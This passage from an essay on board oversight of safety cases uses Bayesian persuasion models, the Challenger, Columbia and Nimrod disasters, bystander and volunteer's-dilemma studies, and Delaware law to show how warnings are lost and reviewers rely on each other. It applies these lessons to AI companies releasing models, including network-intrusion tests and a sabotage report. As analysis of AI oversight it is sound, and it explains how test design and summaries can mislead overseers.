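The board's record would also look good. Every plan it refused would be unsafe, and nine in ten of the plans it approved would be safe, as it required. But on average, the board would gain nothing from the test compared with refusing every plan. If a safe approval gains the board G and an unsafe one loses it 9G, the 700 safe approvals gain 700G and the 77.8 unsafe ones lose 9 × 77.8G, which is also 700G. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that after the most persuasive result, the decision-maker is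 only just willing to do what the persuader wants.

A stricter board leaves the proposer less room.

| Confidence the board requires | Plans approved | Unsafe plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87.5% | 58% |
| 90% | 78% | 26% |
| 95% | 74% | 12% |
| 99% | 71% | 2% |

Raising the approval threshold from 90% to 99% keeps out most of the unsafe plans, and the proposer loses few approvals. But a board that privately thinks 90% is enough will be tempted to approve a plan at 92%.

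All these figures depend on strong assumptions. The proposer and the board agree that 70% of plans are safe. The board knows how the test works, including its error rate, and reasons perfectly from the result. The proposer can tune the test precisely and cares only about approval. He must report whatever the test finds, and the board has no test of its own.

Some of these assumptions overstate the proposer's advantage. Few people at an AI company would be indifferent to releasing a dangerous model, if only because the company would suffer too. The proposer may also not know what the board believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies this problem using the example of a prosecutor who does not know how common guilt is. If the proposer feared that the board believed only 60% of plans were safe, he would have to let through no more than 17% of the unsafe ones to be sure of its approval.

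But honest reporting helps the proposer. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers an institution whose official reports the persuader can sometimes influence. In the safety example, suppose the proposer could secretly turn a failed test into a pass with some probability. If that probability were small, he would have to design a stricter test for a pass to remain believable. If it were above 26%, no pass could bring the board to 90% confidence, because too many unsafe plans would pass through fraud alone. A proposer who wants approval should therefore welcome rules that stop him from altering results, as long as he keeps control of the test's design.

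The most unrealistic assumption is that the board understands the test. Members who can't tell good tools from poor ones don't know q. If they take a pass at face value, the proposer can give them a test that everything passes. Consistent members should suspect this and keep refusing, since such a test leaves their confidence at 70%. A board that approves anyway is trusting the proposer's choice of test. That may be reasonable, but its confidence then comes from that trust rather than from the result.

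### What the people who launched Challenger did not know

In the persuasion model, the board receives the full result. In a large organisation, several people summarise the result before it reaches the board, and they can leave out a lot, as happened with the space shuttle Challenger.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, feared that cold would stop the rings from sealing. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for this one was far colder. On the evening of 27 January 1986, about 12 hours before the launch, the engineers advised NASA in a teleconference not to launch below 53°F.

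NASA's propulsion experts attacked the engineers' data with some reason. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains that hot gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link with cold. The engineers' case would have been stronger if they had included the flights without damage. All four earlier flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer flights. The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that a full display of the data would probably have changed the decision, although Aerossurance notes that nobody may have had all of it in one place.

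Thiokol's team then asked for a short break to confer in private. During the break, senior managers reversed the advice without seeking their engineers' agreement. A colleague told one of the managers to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The participants at the launch site heard only that Thiokol now recommended a launch, and did not know how the company had reached its new position.

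Senior launch officials did not even know there was a dispute. William Lucas, who headed NASA's propulsion centre, told investigators that the "reporting chain" did not require him to pass Thiokol's concerns to those officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the people who made the final decision to launch did not know about the recent trouble with the O-rings, Thiokol's first written recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. They also did not clearly understand Rockwell's separate warning about ice on the launch pad. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all this.

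Information was being lost long before that evening. The Rogers Commission found that as the joint problems grew in number and severity, NASA minimised them in briefings and reports to management. The spaceflight historian Amy Shira Teitel writes that the documents certifying the shuttle as ready to fly did not mention the O-rings. Each senior official could therefore approve the flight based on papers that looked complete.

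*Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, says that the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident ever since. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered another in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA's engineers and managers had come to accept O-ring damage step by step, each time with a technical argument that it was tolerable. If she is right, better reporting might have helped less than the Commission believed, because senior officials could have received reasons not to worry along with the facts. But both accounts agree that the engineers opposed the launch that night, and their opposition would have been new to those officials and easy to explain.

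### Two estimates of the same risk

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, found another gap between engineers and managers. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

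NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two, or about one in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' figure. A board that had heard only the managers' figure would have underestimated the danger by a factor of more than 1,000.

The flight record in early 1986 could not have settled the disagreement. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. A risk of 1 in 100 would produce such a record about 79% of the time, and the managers' 1 in 100,000 would do so almost always, so the record was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate. Feynman complained that officials nonetheless treated past success as evidence of safety, and he compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

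A board could learn from a gap between two risk estimates without knowing which is right. If the people who work on a machine think it is a thousand times more dangerous than the people presenting it do, the presenters need to explain the difference. Board members can only ask for that explanation if they see both estimates. An average or an agreed number would hide the disagreement.

### The briefing slides on Columbia

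On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, and hit its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers spent the following days estimating the damage while the crew was in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported later that year, examined the slides the engineers had used to present their results.

According to the title of one slide, test data indicated "conservatism", which suggested to a hurried reader that the engineers had erred on the side of caution. In small print near the bottom, the engineers gave the volume of the foam that hit Columbia as 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test pieces as 3 cubic inches. The foam was 640 times larger than anything in the tests, so the tests were very weak evidence of the damage it could do. The investigators, drawing on an analysis by Tufte, thought a senior manager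 could easily read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives.

The managers in charge of the flight received even less information than the slide contained. They heard a short oral summary that the engineers had not finished but saw no danger to the flight. Engineers had asked for photographs of the wing in orbit but did not get them. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. In a later test, investigators fired foam at a wing panel and knocked a hole in it about 40 centimetres across.

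The slide was only one reason managers accepted the risk. The engineers had concluded that the shuttle could probably return safely, and managers were used to foam coming off, since it had done so on most flights without disaster. The investigators also blamed NASA's organisation, which led to reforms. They observed that the engineers had ended up having to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. A safety case instead requires the people who claim a system is safe to prove it.

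An AI company could lose a warning in the same way without anyone being dishonest. A tester writes that the model failed all 40 attempts to break into the network using basic tools, but might succeed with better ones. Her manager reports that the model failed all 40 attempts "with standard tools" and that work on the tools continues. An executive tells the board that the model failed all 40 attempts. All three statements are true, but the board doesn't learn that better tools might change the result. If a caveat has an 80% chance of surviving each summary, it has only a 41% chance of surviving four in a row.

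### What board minutes record

NASA's accidents are a biased sample, since investigators rarely study decisions that turn out well. The most direct evidence on ordinary board meetings comes from *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011), which uses uncensored minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover one year per company between 2007 and 2009, with 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings in total. The researchers coded 2,459 updates and decisions from them.

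| What the boards did | How often |
|---|---|
| Chose between two or more options | 1% of issues |
| Voted outright against the chief executive's proposal | 0.9% of decisions |
| Disagreed with it at least in part | 2.5% of decisions |
| Voted without unanimity | 3.3% of decisions |
| Asked for further information or an update | 8% of issues |
| Took an initiative of their own | 8.1% of issues |

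(The working paper's abstract gives 3.3% as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, but that is the figure for split votes. The published version, *What do boards really do?* (2013), gives 2.5%.)

The boards disagreed least about business matters. They rejected all or part of a proposal in 1% of these, against 4.5% for personnel and benefits. When one company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive chose a new one and told the board afterwards, and the board voted only on the legal papers. One board spent two meetings working out which employees should get a company car and of what type. This is consistent with Parkinson's law of triviality, although the minutes do not record how long each discussion took.

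Another board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions, and the choice would greatly change the company's reported results. Experts inside and outside the company disagreed about which set was correct. The directors refused to choose and told the experts to agree on one set, which the board would then approve. They took a position themselves only after several months, when they had no alternative. Directors in this situation recognize that they cannot settle a technical question, so they try to turn it into something they can approve.

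Boards differed in how often they asked for information, from 1% of issues at one company to 21% at another. Two boards considered similar early-retirement plans, and both plans count as approved in the table of votes. One board accepted a single figure for the cost, without the assumptions behind it, and approved the plan almost at once. The other received a detailed breakdown, asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire in their place, and approved the plan only at the next meeting.

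These companies were not deciding whether to launch a dangerous technology, and their directors received only $185 to $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors elsewhere to be more active, but they note that interviews with directors of large American companies produced similar findings.

### Directors who think they doubt alone

The minutes also show that directors often disagreed during the discussion. Many in the minority then voted with the majority, even when the discussion had not persuaded them. Other directors may never voice their doubts. In a 1989 survey cited by the finance researcher Nadya Malenko, 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority position, and one of the main reasons was that they did not want to look incompetent or uninformed. The seven members of Parkinson's committee who don't understand reactors stay silent for the same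 reason.

Silence of this kind can mislead the directors themselves. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when members of a group systematically misjudge what the others privately think. James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors of more than 200 medium-sized American companies for *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (2005). When a company was doing badly, directors underestimated how much their colleagues shared their worries about its strategy, so they kept quiet and the board became less likely to change course.

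A director can easily read too much into a colleague's silence. Suppose she has doubts about the plan and thinks there is a 50% chance that he does too. If she assumes that a colleague with doubts would speak up 90% of the time, his silence should lower her estimate to 9%. But if people with doubts speak up only 20% of the time, her estimate should fall only to 44%. She has good reason to suspect the lower rate of speaking up, because she has doubts and has not spoken either.

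The Stanford Social Innovation Review's account of the study describes the board of a small Denver charity that wanted to provide clean needles to drug users. One outspoken member argued for doing so illegally. The others spent months in meetings about how to do it, each thinking the rest agreed, until the vice president said she was uncomfortable. Several colleagues immediately said they were too.

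Westphal and Bednar found that the problem was worse on boards whose members had different backgrounds and few friendships with each other. This is surprising because people usually blame silence on groups being too close. Safety reviewers from different backgrounds should miss fewer errors, but they may also be less willing to mention the ones they see. The study is about company strategy and relies on directors' self-reports, so the effect may not be equally strong when lives are at stake. The Denver board does suggest that a single open objection can have much more effect than one vote.

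### Whether bad plans disappear before the vote

A defender of boards could reply that low dissent is a sign of good oversight, because managers know what the board will refuse and drop or fix bad proposals before the vote. The board would then see only good proposals and be right to approve them unanimously.

Parts of the evidence support this. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach could not observe conversations outside the boardroom, where a chief executive might learn that a proposal has no chance. In 63% of meetings, the board asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once. Boards could also replace the chief executive, which is a stronger sanction than voting no. Four of the eleven companies did so, or were doing so, in the year under study. In at least two of these cases the board had forced the departure, although it could have looked voluntary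 to outsiders. Similarly, Anthropic revised its first sabotage report after METR raised questions privately. Anyone who looked only at the issues left in METR's final review would have underestimated how much checking took place.

But managers who anticipate the board's reaction select plans that it will approve, and those plans are safe only if the board can tell safe plans from unsafe ones. In the persuasion example, if the proposer quietly drops the 222 plans that fail his test and submits the other 778, the board approves every plan it sees. It has no reason to dissent, yet one in ten of those plans is unsafe. The share would be higher if the board understood less.

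The earlier stage of review can also remove a valid objection instead of fixing the plan. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's managers settled a disagreement before it reached the final decision-makers, as the defence of low dissent says they should, but they did it by overriding their engineers' objection and leaving the plan unchanged.

One of the Israeli boards came close to the same result in its own meeting. Two boards wanted to cut the budgets their chief executives had proposed. The first demanded a new budget. The second gave way when its chief executive said interfering with his budget verged on a vote of no confidence. It approved the original budget even though it had found a problem and discussed it openly.

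A board that rarely dissents may therefore be overseeing plans carefully or not at all. To find out which, someone would need to see the proposals that managers withdrew or changed, learn why, and know whether the approved plans turned out well. For rare catastrophes, evidence of how a plan turned out may come too late, so a company that wants credit for what its board prevents would have to keep drafts of the withdrawn and changed proposals.

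## How responsibility spreads until nobody has checked

A board may also approve an unchecked plan because each member expects somebody else to check it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each person's effort or sense of duty falls when others could also act. It can happen even when no member is lazy or timid. Each may want the plan checked, be able to check it herself, and still have a sensible reason to leave it to a colleague.

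### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which one person's effort benefits a whole group. Suppose n directors decide privately whether to check a safety case. Checking takes effort, which reduces a director's payoff by c. Every director gains b, which is more than c, if at least one of them checks, and nothing otherwise. A director on her own would always check, because b − c is more than zero. With colleagues, she would rather one of them checked, because she would then gain the full b.

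Let q be the probability that any one director does not check. If she checks, she gets b − c for certain. If she doesn't, she gets b unless all n − 1 colleagues also fail to check, so on average she gets b(1 − q^(n−1)). In the symmetric equilibrium, all the directors use the same q and none could do better by changing. The two options must then be worth the same, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better one. Setting them equal gives

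q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody checks if all n directors leave it to the others, which happens with probability

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If checking costs a fifth of what it is worth to each director, the results are as follows.

| Directors | Chance that a given director checks | Chance that nobody checks | Average number who check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 1.6 |
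| 4 | 42% | 12% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 1.6 |

As the board grows, the chance that nobody checks approaches 20%. A board of ten still does more checking on average than a lone director, but its directors coordinate poorly, so sometimes three check the same case and sometimes none does. They also gain nothing by leaving the work to each other, because each ends up with b − c on average, the same as she would get by always checking.

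The benefit b depends on how likely a check is to make a difference. Suppose checking takes 100 hours, and a director would give 10,000 hours of her time to avoid a disaster. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that her check would prevent one, b is worth 500 hours and c/b is 0.2, as in the table. If she thinks the chance is only 0.5%, b is worth 50 hours, and she would not check even if she were the only director. So even without diffusion of responsibility, a board that is already confident in a plan may leave it unchecked because each director thinks a check is unlikely to prevent a disaster.

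The model leaves out a lot, most obviously that directors can talk to each other. Diekmann (1993) notes that the game has other equilibria, in which exactly one person acts, but that players usually cannot reach them without coordination. A chair can coordinate a board simply by telling a particular director to check the case. Asking for volunteers is less reliable. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, studied a version in which people volunteer anonymously and only one of them has to do the work, which reduces the average work per volunteer. The chance that nobody volunteers still rises with the size of the group.

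Directors may also be able to see what their colleagues are doing. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, points out that people who can observe each other have to decide how long to wait before volunteering, in the hope that someone else will go first. Directors may all wait so long that the board votes before anyone has checked the plan.

Larger groups don't always do worse. In Guha's *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (2020), the players dislike uncertain odds, and somebody always volunteers once the group is large enough. Some members then do the work every time and others never do it.

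### Bystanders who can and cannot see each other

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published the best-known experiment on diffusion of responsibility in 1968, as *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students in New York sat in separate rooms and took turns talking over an intercom about college life. They then heard a recording of what seemed to be another student having a severe epileptic seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those who believed there were four.

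These figures do not show that a victim is worse off in a crowd, though people often conclude that they do. If five listeners each had a 31% chance of going for help, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would go is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. With two listeners at 62% each, it is 86%. The victim's chances would have been almost the same in all three conditions, because each person's reluctance cancels out the advantage of numbers. This is only a calculation, since the other listeners were recordings too.

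On real streets, having more bystanders does seem to make help more likely. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) analysed surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. On average, fewer than four of the 16 bystanders present intervened, so most people still left it to others. But each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would help by about 10%.

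PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* reports that Philpot and colleagues counted even a calming gesture or touch as help, and that they concede this definition may be too broad. The cameras also covered nightlife districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. The study could not show that more bystanders caused more help.

In the street study, everyone could see the fight and whether anyone had stepped in, while the students in New York could see neither the victim nor one another. A director deciding whether to read a technical appendix is more like the students, because an unread appendix doesn't look like an emergency and she cannot see whether her colleagues have read it.

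### When no single vote seems to matter

A director may know what she ought to do and still believe it will make no difference. Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied this belief by offering students in Bonn €10 each to agree to the killing of healthy mice. (These were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, as the students learned afterwards.) Of the students who decided alone about one mouse, 46% took the money. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, knowing that all eight mice would die if any student in the group took the money. In these groups, 59% of students took it, and every group's mice died.

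The rule accounts for most of the extra deaths. Even if group members had been as willing to refuse as the lone students, the chance that all eight would refuse would have been only 0.54⁸, or less than 1%. The part that concerns responsibility is the rise from 46% to 59% in the share of students who chose killing, and it depended heavily on what students expected of each other. Students who thought their decision ten percentage points more likely to be decisive were about eight points less likely to choose killing. Of the seventeen students who guessed that nobody else in their group would take the money, only one took it.

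When Falk and Szech asked uninvolved people to predict behaviour in a similar experiment, their guesses were much the same as the students', which suggests that the students had not adjusted theirs to excuse their choices. In that experiment, students could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 if everyone gave and nothing if anyone kept the money. Students deciding alone kept it 40% of the time. In groups, students kept it 58% of the time when they decided at the same time and 72% of the time when they decided in turn, although the difference between the two kinds of group could be due to chance. Students who learned that someone before them had kept the money almost never gave.

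Repetition made the groups more selfish. In a second round, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in one kind of group and 14.2 in the other, but barely changed among students deciding alone. Falk, Neuber and Szech published the research in 2020 under the same title, and again reported that the effect grows with experience. Members of a board that meets every month also see repeatedly how little one vote changes.

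A director who believes her vote won't change the outcome is often right. On a board of five that decides by majority, her vote is decisive only if the other four split two against two. If each of them independently votes yes 95% of the time, this happens in 6 × 0.95² × 0.05², or 1.4%, of cases. If one objection were enough to stop the plan, her vote would be decisive whenever the other four voted yes, which is 81% of the time.

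This counts only votes, but an objection can also change other people's minds, as it did at the Denver charity. Directors also don't take cash to do harm. A director who skips the technical papers gains a free evening, and may not see skipping them as a moral choice. The experiments are better evidence of how people excuse themselves than of how often directors do so.

### Layers of review that fail together

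Companies add layers of review so that one reviewer might catch what another misses. This works well if reviewers fail independently. Suppose three reviewers each catch half of the flaws in a safety case. If their misses are independent, 12.5% of flaws (0.5³) get past all three. If the second and third trust the first instead of checking, 50% get through, even though all three have signed.

There are many possibilities in between.

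| How the three reviewers work | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|
| All three check separately | 12.5% |
| The second and third each have a 50% chance of trusting the first instead of checking | 28% |
| All three check, but 30% of flaws are of a kind that none of them can see | 32% |
| The second and third always trust the first | 50% |

In the third row, the reviewers work hard and never confer. Each still catches half of all flaws, but they share a blind spot. At an AI company, the safety team, the executives and the board committee may all rely on one test report. If the testers gave the model poor tools, that mistake weakens all three reviews.

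Three reviewers can miss more flaws than one. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone catches half the flaws, but each of three reviewers catches only 20% because they work less hard when there are two others. Then 0.8³, or 51%, of the flaws get past all three, compared with 50% for the single reviewer.

After the attacks of September 2001, many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might mean less security. A new guard might be working for terrorists. Guards who know that others are on duty may be less vigilant. And managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid, such as keeping dangerous material at more sites.

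The last danger is easy to overlook because it arises outside the review. A proposer who trusts the reviewers to catch his mistakes may submit a less careful case, and executives may attempt a riskier release because so many people will look at it first. Thiokol's managers relied on a backup in a similar way when they recommended launching Challenger. Each joint in the shuttle's boosters had two O-rings, so that the second could seal the joint if the first failed, and the managers wrote that if the first ring did not seat, the second would. But the rings were made of the same rubber, and the cold affected both.

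Some backups improve safety, and Sagan did not claim otherwise. A second jet engine makes a flight over the ocean much safer, and engineers can test whether the two engines fail independently. But keeping reviewers independent takes deliberate effort, because they read each other's comments, know who has already signed and have their own work to finish.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not get to. The design flaws behind the fire dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Three organisations should have found these flaws when they produced a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005.

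The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary.

| Organisation | Its part in the safety case | What it failed to do |
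|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Identify and assess the hazards | It left many hazards unassessed and did not tell its customer how many. |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team | Manage the work, then deal with the remaining risks | It did not read BAE's reports carefully or otherwise check the work. |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Act as independent adviser | It never clarified what its role was, and signed off without reading any of the reports. |

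A safety team keeps a hazard log, a list of what might go wrong and what the team has done about each item. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some marked both. For many of these, BAE had written only a vague recommendation that someone do further work. Hazard H73, which covered the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified.

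At the handover meetings, BAE's managers gave the impression that they had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that they deliberately concealed how much was left. The Ministry's team believed them. It had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project and had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ's representative had not been well briefed and asked no useful questions. The Ministry's team and QinetiQ then both signed off BAE's work. Haddon-Cave recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech, that this happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

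The Ministry's team had a second chance to catch the problem when it decided what to do about the remaining hazards, but it classed H73 as "Tolerable". A hot-air duct on another Nimrod had burst in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

Each organisation had some reason to rely on the others. The Ministry's team had the manufacturer's word that the work was complete, and an adviser who raised no objection. QinetiQ could assume that BAE knew its own aircraft and that the Ministry was managing its own contract. BAE knew that the work was unfinished, but it could leave the open hazards to whoever carried out the "further work". QinetiQ's signature showed only that it trusted BAE, but anyone who saw the signatures would have thought that a manufacturer had analysed the hazards, a customer had accepted the analysis and an independent company had checked it.

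They also all assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this mattered as much as their reliance on each other. People who are sure an aircraft is safe expect to gain almost nothing from checking it, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. NASA officials had likewise treated past flights as proof of safety.

The failure probably involved both dishonesty by BAE, which concealed the gaps, and diffusion of responsibility. Haddon-Cave blames the Ministry's team and QinetiQ for not reading the reports, which suggests that a careful reader would have seen how much was missing. BAE's managers could mislead their customer in a meeting only because nobody in the room had read the reports.

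Pressure on the Ministry also contributed. *The Nimrod Review* recounts that the Ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, and that an internal team had warned in 1998 of low staffing and declining experience. But extra staff might not have helped if they had trusted the same reports.

According to Haddon-Cave, the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base, who knew the aircraft best, were not involved in writing its safety case, and few knew that it existed. He also found that auditors of military safety cases in general tended to examine the process instead of the substance. He still considered safety cases invaluable, but he wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write them in-house, with a major role for front-line staff, and to call them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming that the equipment was safe.

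### The problem of many hands

So many people contributed to the loss of Nimrod XV230 that it is hard to say who was responsible, and most of their contributions would have been harmless if others had done their jobs. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). When many officials shape a decision in many ways, it may be difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

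Thompson rejected two common ways of assigning blame when responsibility is spread across many people. One holds the person at the top responsible for everything. This gives the public someone to blame, but a minister who resigns over an aircraft he had never heard of barely influenced what went wrong, and the people who did influence it keep their jobs. The other blames the organisation as a whole. This treats the engineer who objected the same as the manager who overruled him, and it gives no one in particular a reason to act differently next time.

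Thompson preferred to judge individuals. He held an official responsible if her act or omission contributed to the outcome and she did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. She need not have been the only cause, or even a necessary one. He therefore gave little weight to the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing, which many of the students in Bonn seem to have used. Even if her refusal would not have changed the result, she still took part.

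Ignorance is a better excuse for a director, but only if she could not reasonably have known. The QinetiQ managers did not know that the safety case had many flaws, but they could have found out by reading it, which was their job. A director has a much stronger excuse if she asked to see the objections to a plan and the proposer deceived her than if she never asked.

Haddon-Cave similarly criticised the organisations but also singled out ten people: three managers at BAE, three members of the Ministry's team, two managers at QinetiQ and two senior officers who had overseen the cuts. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), issued the day after he published, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures and apologised unreservedly.

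After an accident, an investigator who knows the outcome can easily find many people who should have noticed something, and staff who expect to be judged this way may spend their time protecting themselves. Judging people after the accident is also too late to help the victims. Responsibility prevents accidents only if people know, before the decision, which part of the safety case each of them has to answer for.

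### What Delaware law asks of directors

Company law governs how far directors may rely on other people. Delaware's courts matter most in the United States because so many large companies are incorporated there, including Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm.

Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on outside experts if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence. A director who approves a model's release because a qualified safety team recommended it would normally be safe from liability, even if the team was wrong.

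The rule makes sense, because no director could personally check everything a large company does, and few capable people would join a board if they had to. But a director must actually have relied on something. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of a railcar-leasing company agreed to sell it without reading the agreement, after a two-hour meeting at which the chief executive spoke for 20 minutes. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they were grossly negligent, and that his talk did not count as a report they could rely on, because he hardly knew the terms himself.

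In 1986, Delaware's legislature let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. To win damages from these directors, shareholders usually have to show something worse, such as disloyalty or bad faith. In a case about safety, they typically argue, usually without success, that the directors made no good-faith effort to oversee the company. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, set out this duty in *Caremark* (1996). Directors breach it if they completely fail to set up any system for reporting risks to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

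Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had to recall all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak killed three people. A shareholder obtained the board's records and found no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no procedure requiring managers to report problems to the board. Managers had received several alarming reports that the board's minutes did not mention. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court did not think this was enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, so the directors had to make an effort to monitor it themselves.

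Two years later, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and managers reported on it only when they chose to. After the first crash, in October 2018, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. In February 2019, they postponed any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished theirs. The second crash came the following month. The court did not accept the regulator's certification of the aircraft as a substitute for oversight by the board.

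Both courts were deciding only whether the cases could go ahead, so they assumed the shareholders' allegations were true. Neither found the directors liable. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and the company agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

The rulings limit how far a board can leave safety to others. Directors may rely on experts, but they have to make sure the experts' warnings can reach them, and they cannot assume that a regulator is overseeing safety for them. A board like Blue Bell's, which never put safety on its agenda, can no longer count on its ignorance to protect it.

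The courts ask whether a board tried to oversee safety and leave the technical judgement to the company. The directors of an AI company could probably meet this standard by creating a safety committee, scheduling regular reports, following up on warnings and recording all this in the minutes, even if nobody checked the safety case itself. If they relied in good faith on an adviser who, like QinetiQ, had signed without reading the reports, section 141(e) might well protect them, provided they had chosen the adviser with care and had no reason for suspicion.

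Shareholders bring lawsuits of this kind on the company's behalf to recover its losses, and any damages go to the company. The families of people who die in an accident have to sue in other ways. A director who thinks only about this liability therefore has much less reason to worry about harm to everyone else than about harm to the company.

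## Getting an independent technical check to the board

Directors who can't check a safety case themselves have to rely on someone who can, and Delaware law protects their reliance on an outside expert only if the company chose the expert with reasonable care. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she knows too little to settle the matter herself. A director is in this position if her company's head of testing says a model cannot break into computer networks and an outside assessor says it probably can.

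Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

### Five kinds of evidence

A director can follow parts of an argument without being an expert. She can confirm that the testers made 40 attempts, but she can't judge whether their tools were as good as a criminal's. When she can't judge a point, she can still notice who answers objections and who avoids them. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of who knows more, though he warns that a quick, smooth reply may reflect only a practised style. The evening before Challenger's launch, NASA's experts found real weaknesses in the engineers' data, and a lay listener could easily have thought NASA had won the exchange.

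If other experts agree with one side, how they reached their views matters more than how many of them there are. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement is not evidence that he is right, because they would also have agreed if he were wrong. Suppose a director is 80% confident in an assessor's verdict and asks for a second opinion. If the second expert works separately, and would agree with 90% of correct verdicts and 40% of wrong ones, his agreement raises her confidence to 90%. If he mostly trusts the first assessor, and would agree with 98% of correct verdicts and 90% of wrong ones, his agreement raises her confidence only to 81%. She should therefore ask him what he did before he heard the first verdict.

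Credentials work best in fields such as bridge engineering, where examiners have learned from many successes and failures. AI safety cases are too new for that. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning probably understands models, but she may not be able to find a gap in a safety argument. The people best able to vouch for her may work for an AI company or have recently left one.

A board can judge experts' conflicts of interest without technical knowledge. The head of testing may own stock that will rise after a release, and the assessor may want another contract. But a director who discounts both experts for these reasons still doesn't know which of them is right. Comparing the two also won't reveal a bias that their whole profession shares.

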